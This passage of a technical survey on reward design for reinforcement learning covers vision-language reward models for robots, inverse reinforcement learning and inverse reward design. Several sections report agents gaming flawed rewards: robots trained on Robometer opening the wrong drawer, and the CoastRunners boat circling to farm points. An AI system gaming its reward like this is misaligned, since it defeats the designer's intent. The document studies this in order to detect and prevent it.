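A model that gives unreliable scores may still be able to pick the better of two images. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, had a vision-language model compare pairs of images from the agent's own training. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then answers that the first is better, the second is better, or it can't tell. A small neural network $r$ learns from the clear answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 0 is

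$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)} + e^{r(1)}}$$

If the reward network $r$ gives two images equal rewards, the predicted probability that the vision-language model picks either one as closer to the goal is 50%. If the rewards differ by 2, the predicted probability that it picks the higher-reward image is 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the model's actual answers as probable as possible, and the agent then uses $r$ as its reward. As the agent improves, the vision-language model compares newer images and $r$ keeps learning from its answers.

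Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth, straightening a rope and opening a drawer. The method beat the other image-based rewards on all seven. On six, it did at least as well as a version that used correct comparisons from the simulator's own reward. CLIP similarity solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. Asking the vision-language model for a score from 0 to 1 also worked less well. On the drawer task, most of its scores were 0, so the network probably learned to predict 0 everywhere.

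The comparisons were least accurate when the two images showed similar progress. Even along a perfect demonstration, the learned reward had many dips, and when the task was to sweep a cube into a hole, it did not peak at the end. An agent that optimises such a reward can get stuck at a local peak before it finishes the task. Newer comparisons can correct mistakes that only the small network makes, but not those the vision-language model also makes.

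Wang, Sun and colleagues also used the simulator to simplify the three robot-arm tasks by centring the camera on the object, starting the gripper close to it, and making the robot transparent in the images. A reward based on such images can't distinguish pulling a drawer open from knocking it open.

### Estimating progress from video

A single image doesn't show what happened before it. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave a model 30 frames from a whole video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. For an expert's video with $T$ frames, they took the correct answer at frame $t$ to be $t/T$.

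GVL shuffles a video's frames before asking a vision-language model to score them, because when the frames were in order, the model tended to give scores that rose steadily whatever the video showed. Only the first frame stays in place, to show which way time runs, since many videos would look equally plausible backwards.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues measured accuracy with *value-order correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. VOC is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets and on 250 two-handed tasks of their own. Most scores on the 50 datasets were strongly positive, although the model had no training on these robots.

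Any score that rises over time gets a high VOC, even if it doesn't measure progress on the task. An agent could exploit such a score by moving its arm to where demonstrations usually end, without the object. The GVL experiments didn't test for this because they used the estimates to filter recordings, detect success and learn from existing data, not to train an agent by trial and error.

### Training on constructed failures

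Most collections of robot recordings contain mainly successes, so a model trained on them learns little about failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the task was only partly done. Each video gets a score from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement.

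Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on about 45,000 scored examples. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger one was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for the same model before this training. Without the constructed failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

A real robot arm then practised two tasks with a reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials.

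| Source of the reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% is only five attempts, but the improvement over the starting policy is clear.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains its model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including real failures. How far a failed attempt got at each moment is hard to judge, so from these recordings the model learns only that a success is better than a failure at the same task. It also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction and on successes played partly backwards, a technique from the earlier ReWiND. Across several uses, including learning by trial and error, robots trained with Robometer had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success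 rate of those trained with the best alternative.

Constructed failures don't cover everything that can go wrong. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a dropped object falls forwards in time, so reversed videos don't show what a drop looks like. A changed instruction usually describes a different task, so it doesn't represent failures where only one detail is wrong, such as putting the right object in the wrong place. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading reward models gave too much credit for unsafe, clumsy or only superficially successful behaviour. Including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the training data reduced these errors.

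### Opening the wrong drawer

In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of agents trained on it. But a reward model can be accurate on average and still make mistakes that an agent will exploit. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further out.

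| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The problem also occurred on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

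The success rate rose, so it would not have revealed a problem on its own. Robometer's overall accuracy on the starting policy's attempts was also misleading. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

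The effect follows from how training changes the policy. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then produces each possible attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt received the average reward for its kind of outcome, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to roughly 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to roughly 23%.

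Before training, a designer can have the starting policy make some attempts, label and score the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures earn more reward than the attempts they could replace. This test needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training in seven of them.

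They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place, re-renders the images and scores them, so pulling the wrong drawer earns no extra reward. With this change, Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

### Accuracy in late 2026

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published a comparison of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. People had marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part. The table shows some of the evaluators, with their scores on video from a single camera.

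| Evaluator | VOC | Agreement on final results | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none reported |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

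The second column of numbers shows how closely the ranking of finished attempts matches how complete they really were, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last two columns cover one-second intervals in which the robot lost progress.

The best evaluators are useful for judging finished attempts. When attempts at the same task ended at different stages of completion, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would do so less than half the time. No evaluator was reliable from moment to moment. General-purpose models reported a setback much more often than usual when a robot dropped something, but barely more often than usual when it put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

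Accuracy also depends on how the frames are presented. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, it detected 36% of setbacks, up from 24%, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with ordered frames than with GVL's shuffled ones, and better still with pairs, so the shuffling that helped in 2024 may no longer help. Larger versions of the same specialised model scored about the same as smaller ones.

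*Precision*, the share of reported successes that are real, matters especially early in training. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) argues that a reward model needs high precision to avoid teaching the wrong behaviour, and enough sensitivity to give the agent successes to learn from. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, a detector that recognises 90% of successes but also accepts 10% of failures will reward about 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures. About two thirds of the rewards then go to failures.

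### Touching the cup without holding it

Suppose a robot has to lift a cup. An image of its fingers gripping the cup firmly can look almost the same as an image of them touching both sides without holding it. If the fingers reach the cup halfway through a demonstration, a model trained to predict $t/T$ learns to score such an image at about 0.5. This is reasonable for demonstrations, where the touch always leads to a lift, but a robot that is still learning will often touch the cup and fail to lift it, and the image will still score about 0.5.

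An image can look like part of a successful attempt even when the robot is not on its way to success, because success also depends on the forces between the fingers and the cup and on the robot's policy. A robot that can correct a weak grip is closer to success than one that can't, even if both are in the same position. A score based on resemblance to the goal can also fall when a robot lets go to get a better grip, even though this may improve its chances.

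A better model can't always solve this. If two states produce the same image, $\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2)$, any reward computed from that image alone is the same for both. Distinguishing them requires more information, such as a second camera, a force sensor in the fingers, or a later frame that shows whether the cup rises with the hand. A misleading score of 0.5 does less harm as a potential, as in Dopamine-RL, than as a reward at every step, because a per-step reward keeps accumulating while the robot touches the cup.

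### Four checks before training

A designer can look for perceptual errors by changing one thing at a time, as with the tests for reward code.

| Check | What to change | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed camera | Show the same attempt from another angle | Stay about the same |
| Hidden object | Block the view of the cup at the decisive moment | Indicate that it is uncertain |
| Changed background | Change the colours, lighting or table | Stay about the same |
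| Different physics, similar picture | Compare a firm grip with a touch | Differ once the robot tries to lift |

In a simulator, the camera and background checks only require rendering recorded attempts again. Current models have trouble with all four.

Liang, Lin and colleagues found that, for models that take several views, changing which camera came first altered the judgement more often than repeating the same input did. Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none could report that the view was insufficient. When no camera showed the task at all, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. Additional cameras helped models that process each view separately. A robot can also block the view by moving its arm in front of the cup, so the hidden-object check is worth running even with a fixed camera.

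*Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that models trained on large collections of demonstrations often misjudge scenes that have the same meaning but look different. The humanoid's improvement from 36% to 91% after a change of colours is an early example of this sensitivity to appearance.

The benchmark tests the last kind of error with attempts such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. It groups these with attempts that don't follow the instruction, for example by using the wrong object. Three of the evaluators scored at least half of the failures in this combined group as high as a typical completed attempt, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer scored few of them that high.

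A useful fifth check is to change the instruction. When Luo and colleagues named the upper drawer in the instruction instead of the middle one, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

### Running cost

A language model writes reward code once, or a few dozen times in a search, and running the code then takes only some arithmetic at each step. Zhang and colleagues used code to track subtasks because calling a language model at every step takes a lot of time and computation. Visual methods differ widely in how often they run a large model.

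| Method | Use of the large model |
|---|---|
| Reward code | Only to write or revise the program |
| VLM-RM | One image per step |
| RL-VLM-F | At most 500 to 20,000 comparisons per task, then a small network at each step |
| GVL | One request with 30 frames per video |
| RoboReward | One video per attempt |
| Robometer, as a dense reward | One video per step, showing the attempt so far |

Rocamonde and colleagues needed four GPUs to render images and run CLIP, but only one to update the policy. In a fast simulator, rendering alone can take longer than simulating the physics, whereas reward code can be run without images.

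A real robot is usually slower than the model that scores its attempts. In the RoboReward experiment, the robot practised each task for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. If every attempt had run to the limit, the model would have scored about 86 videos per task, whereas a model that gives a reward at every step would have produced 6,000 scores. Systems such as ROOT use the vision-language model less often, because it processes recordings only between training runs.

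*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends counting human work separately from the computing used to run models, search for rewards and train policies. With visual scoring, people don't have to find a variable for every part of the goal, but they do have to place the cameras, adjust the appearance of simulated scenes and label enough attempts to find out what the model gets wrong.

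## Inferring the reward from demonstrations, comparisons or a draft reward

A person who can't write a formula for a task can often do the task, pick the better of two attempts, or write a rough reward that works under familiar conditions. Each of these is evidence from which an algorithm can infer the reward the person has in mind. This is difficult mainly because many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

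### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a robot arm has to hand someone a mug of coffee, and a laptop is on the table between them. The arm can carry the mug over the laptop or around it, and a person guiding the arm always goes around. Let $a$ be the reward for going around and $b$ the reward for going over. Going around is optimal whenever $a \geq b$, so the demonstrations fit the pairs $(a, b)$ = (1, 0), (1000, 0) and (0, −1). They also fit (0, 0), but a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour and an agent can learn nothing from it.

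Requiring the person's choice to be strictly better rules out the constant reward but leaves the other three. The difference between 1 and 1000 matters when going around has a drawback, such as taking longer.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying by a positive number, adding potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent trains in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but not necessarily in another one. This result assumes unlimited data and a correct model of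 the demonstrator. It also assumes that a perfectly optimal demonstrator uses every action that ties for best, which rules out the constant reward.

Behaviour cloning skips the reward and trains the agent to copy the demonstrations directly. But a small mistake can take the agent to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. An agent with a reward can work out how to recover, and it can depart from the demonstrations where another route serves the same purpose better.

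### Maximum-entropy inference

People are not perfectly consistent. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that they choose better trajectories more often but not always. It describes each trajectory $\tau$ by a list of feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, such as the number of steps, and gives each feature a weight $\theta$. The probability of a trajectory is

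$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot \phi}$ over all possible trajectories. A constant reward now predicts that the person goes over the laptop half the time, so it no longer explains someone who rarely does.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of one demonstration's probability is $\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$. The first part changes with the weights at the rate $\phi(\tau)$. The second changes at the rate of the average feature counts that the current weights predict. The gradient, which gives the direction of the next update, is therefore

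$$\nabla_\theta = \text{observed feature counts} - \text{expected feature counts}$$

If the person does something more often than the weights predict, its weight goes up. If the two match, learning stops.

For the mug, take two features:

| Path | Steps | Steps over the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Over | 4 | 2 |
| Around | 6 | 0 |

The person goes around in nine demonstrations out of ten, so the observed averages are 5.8 steps and 0.2 steps over the laptop. Both weights start at 0, which makes the two paths equally likely and gives expected averages of 5 and 1. The gradient is +0.8 for steps and −0.8 for the laptop. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and −0.4. The path over the laptop now has a total reward of 0.8 and the path around it 2.4, so the predicted chance of going around is

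$$\frac{e^{2.4}}{e^{0.8} + e^{2.4}} \approx 83\%$$

The next gradient is only +0.14 and −0.14. The updates continue until the prediction reaches 90%, at weights of about 0.55 and −0.55.

These weights imply that the person likes long paths. Weights of −0.2 and −1.3 fit the demonstrations equally well, but imply that the person dislikes detours and dislikes carrying coffee over a laptop even more. Without the laptop, the robot would take the longest path it can find under the first weights and go straight under the second. A few demonstrations without the laptop would show whether the person likes long paths, but more demonstrations with it would not.

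Realistic tasks have too many trajectories to compute $Z$. One solution is to train a policy on the current weights and use its average feature counts as the expected ones. The agent then has to train again, at least briefly, after every update.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For these, an algorithm can show a person two recordings, $A$ and $B$, and ask which is better. The algorithm usually models the answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, which RL-VLM-F applies to pairs of images. For recordings, the formula uses the sum of the rewards in each. If the rewards in $A$ add up to 3 and those in $B$ to 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers $A$ is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^2)$, or 73%. The maximum-entropy formula is the same when only two trajectories are possible.

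Only the difference between the two sums matters, so comparisons don't fully determine the reward. For example, adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between recordings of equal length, but in a task that ends on completion, it gives the agent an incentive not to finish.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes comparisons as the most widely used kind of subjective feedback, largely because they are practical to collect in bulk. It also lists noisy or ambiguous answers, high labelling costs and privacy as problems. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) points out that each answer carries at most one bit of information, and that learning one reward function often takes thousands of answers. If the current model assigns 99% probability to an answer, asking the question yields only 0.08 bits on average.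 Choosing pairs whose answers the model predicts with less confidence can save effort, but the answers add little information if the person can't tell the two options apart.

Comparisons don't require anyone to perform the task well. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* mentions T-REX, which recovers rewards from demonstrations of varying quality, and PEBBLE, which actively selects which comparisons to request and recalculates the rewards of stored experience when the reward model changes.

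### Inverse reward design

A hand-written reward is also evidence of what its author wants. The author usually tries it in a few environments and keeps it because the agent behaves well there. If a reward for crossing dirt and grass leaves out lava, the author may not mind lava or may never have thought of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent infer the range of rewards the author might have meant and act cautiously where those rewards differ.

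"Inverse Reward Design" starts from the reward design problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto, but attributes the difference between the written reward and the true one to the designer's mistakes rather than the agent's limits as a learner.

The core assumption is that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they would truly value in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true reward, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of an agent that follows the written reward there. Then

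$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that any weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone sees the written reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$ over all the rewards the designer could have written, with $\tilde\phi$ the feature counts for each reward.

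Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across grass.

| Possible true reward | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance that the designer writes the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Grass is good | 0 | 2 | 12% |

If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the dirt reward raises the probability of "grass is bad" to 88%. Now suppose the true weight on lava could be −10, 0 or 10. Neither training route crosses lava, so the designer's choice doesn't change how likely each of these values is.

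The sum $\tilde Z(w)$ takes the most computation, because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums over only a random sample of possible rewards. The second replaces the sum with its counterpart from maximum-entropy inference. With the second, the agent in effect computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of it, and infers a reward from them.

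The agent then needs a way to use its uncertainty. Maximising the average reward would throw the uncertainty away: the average of −10, 0 and 10 is 0, so the robot would drive straight across the lava. Instead, it draws a set of weights $w_i$ from the inferred distribution and picks the trajectory $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i \, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Choosing the worst weights separately at each step worked much better than choosing one worst set for the whole trajectory. A limited sample may not contain a single set of weights that is bad for every kind of terrain.

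Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because adding the same number to a feature in every state can change which trajectory has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which is best under any one reward. Of three reference points, the average feature values in the training environment worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar. When the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) states the aim more generally as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

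### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared how often a robot using the method touched lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

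| Version | What the written reward uses | What goes wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator per terrain, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training, so it is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Indicators from two sensors that agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with a linear reward fitted to samples of safe terrain | Lava gets an arbitrary reward |
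| Classifier | The output of a program that recognises only dirt, grass and target | Some lava squares pass for the target |

The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. In the reward-hacking version, it went to a target that both sensors recognised. It avoided lava about as well with raw observations as with ready-made indicators, although nobody had told it that lava existed. The classifier version was much harder for every method. Because the classifier labels each square separately, it is fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target, and a single mistake is enough to draw the literal robot to lava.

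No human designers took part. In the first two versions the experimenters drew the written rewards at random, and in the other two they used fixed values for each terrain (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass). The results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but they don't establish whether real designers make the assumed kind of mistakes. The model treats errors as independent, whereas a designer who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in every term.

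The method also requires a description of the training environment, repeated planning, and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the features were each square's colour values, for instance, a weighted sum of them probably could not express "avoid lava". *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards need not have the same form as the written ones, so a designer can write a simple formula while the agent considers more complicated ones.

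A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods assume something about how a person's behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate's papers analyse three standard models. In the first, the demonstrator is optimal. In the second, the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. In the third, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random. This bonus can represent limited planning ability, as when a traveller prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several tight connections.

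The optimality model tolerates no deviation. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and the others at least occasionally. The temperature, which sets how consistent the demonstrator is, can be wrong without changing how the inferred reward ranks policies. The third model tolerates more deviation than the optimality model but less than the Boltzmann model.

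A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose an environment has three states (start, middle and end), where going straight from start to end earns 1 and going through the middle earns nothing. An altered reward adds 990 for entering the middle and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 therefore predicts the same behaviour under both rewards and can't determine which one the person has. If the true factor is 0.98, the detour earns 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 under the altered reward, which is more than the 1 earned by going straight.

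The same happens when the algorithm's model of the dynamics is wrong. If the model gives an action two equally likely outcomes, rewards of +100 and −100 for them average to zero. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, the same rewards average +20.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart. With any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, the inferred reward can be about that far from the true one.

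Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone chooses between two actions that differ in value by only 0.01. The Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1 predicts that they pick the better action 50.25% of the time. Swapping the values reverses the preference but changes how often each action is chosen by only half a percentage point, and telling the two cases apart would take more than 100,000 observed choices.

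These are worst-case results. The three-state example needs rewards of about a thousand when the goal is worth 1, and an algorithm that prefers small weights on a few sensible features might never produce such rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove such cases, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors, but better models reduced those errors.

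More realistic models describe, for example, people who avoid risk or who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Learning the model of the person together with the reward is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that looks only for the simplest joint explanation can always find degenerate solutions. Errors in the reward matter less if the aim is only to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, because a wrong reward can still produce the right actions.

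### Language models that supply the features

Maximum-entropy inference sets the weights better than language models do, but someone has to choose the features. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) leaves that choice to a language model. GPT-4o receives the environment's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a Python function that computes the features. For running tasks, the picture overlays several moments of the movement, while for opening a drawer, experts picked out four frames.

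The system starts with equal weights and alternates between training a policy and updating the weights from the difference in feature counts between the agent and the demonstration. After each update it rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. When learning ends, the system gives GPT-4o both sets of feature counts, and GPT-4o revises the features.

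Chen and colleagues compared ELEMENTAL with Eureka on nine Isaac Gym tasks, using GPT-4o for both and five demonstrations per task. The table shows five of the tasks, each scored in its own units, and higher is better.

| Task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL without pictures | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Running on four legs (Ant) | 6.88 | 8.49 | 8.16 | 7.00 |
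| Flying a quadcopter | −0.22 | −0.30 | −1.01 | −0.27 |
| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 11.12 | 22.97 | 18.52 | 23.70 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

ELEMENTAL did better than Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, by an average of 42.3%. On the Shadow hand, Eureka never produced a reward that ran, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a 100% improvement. Without that task, the average is about 35%. Inverse reinforcement learning without GPT-4o's features failed on most tasks, and so did behaviour cloning. ELEMENTAL also needed its revision step, without which it scored 0.02 on the Allegro hand.

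Chen and colleagues also changed the running task by reversing the order of the state variables, weakening gravity or asking the robot to run backwards. ELEMENTAL scored on average 47% higher than Eureka across these three variants. They suspect that GPT-4o has partly memorized the published rewards for the original tasks, which would help Eureka less on the variants.

The comparison favours ELEMENTAL in two ways. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task on average and Eureka took 68, so Eureka could have searched more than twice as long given equal time. The demonstrations also came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so a working reward existed before the experiment began. A person might find it hard to give five good demonstrations with a robot hand, and ELEMENTAL does worse with poor ones.

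Language can also narrow down which features matter. Hwang and colleagues use the task with the mug and the laptop, whose state has 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's gripper, the table, the laptop and a person. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks the relevant numbers. During training, the program adds random noise to the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove information the reward needs.

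If the instruction is only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues' method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. In the two-feature example above, marking path length as irrelevant would set its weight to 0 and leave a weight of about −1.1 for the laptop. The result would still be slightly wrong if the person also dislikes detours.

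In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole reward as code without a description of the task. It is given states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and revises its programs until they score the expert states higher. The rule for judging these programs comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's own. In some tasks, an agent is then trained on the best program, and its attempts are added to the random behaviour as negative examples, which helps to expose faults in the reward.

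On BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce a reward that perfectly separated expert states from other states. An agent trained on one reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, an older imitation method that had 2,000 demonstrations per task. But a reward that separates states perfectly can still be hard to learn from. On a task with two doors, the agent got stuck with the first version of the reward until the language model reshaped it to rise steadily along the demonstrations. When the task was to open a matching door, the agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward.

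Negative examples can also be too easy to distinguish from positive ones. For tasks in an Android phone's Clock app, Sapora and colleagues took the negative examples from other apps, so a program that only recognised the Clock app would have separated the two groups. The language model could move Clock screens that showed an unfinished task to the negative group, but this relies on its own judgement of whether the task is finished. The method also had trouble with a simulated humanoid, probably because language models are poor at reasoning about long lists of numbers.

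### When to infer a reward instead of writing one

Writing the reward as code is usually better if the environment has variables for everything that matters and success is easy to define. In the key-and-door task, one line of code can check whether the agent has reached the square, so demonstrations would only add work and ambiguity.

Inference is more useful when people know which terms the reward needs but not how to weight them. Most people can't say how many extra centimetres a robot should move to keep coffee away from a laptop, but they can show it an acceptable path. A language model can propose distance from the laptop and path length as features, and demonstrations in varied layouts can set the weights. If nobody can perform the movement, as with a humanoid's gait, people can compare recordings instead, though this takes many more answers.

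Inverse reward design is useful when a reward works in testing but the agent will encounter things the tests didn't include. It is worth the extra computation when entering unknown terrain could destroy a robot and avoiding it requires only a detour. If the only way to the target leads through unfamiliar terrain, the cautious robot may not go at all, and someone has to tell it whether the terrain is safe.

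## Testing whether the agent exploits the reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of specification gaming, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

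OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. This was reasonable for human players, since someone who races around the course hits targets on the way.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. Making this reward potential-based would remove the incentive to circle. But the score gave no direct reward for progress around the course, so a designer would also have to add a reward for finishing.

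### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, which captures the intended goal, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

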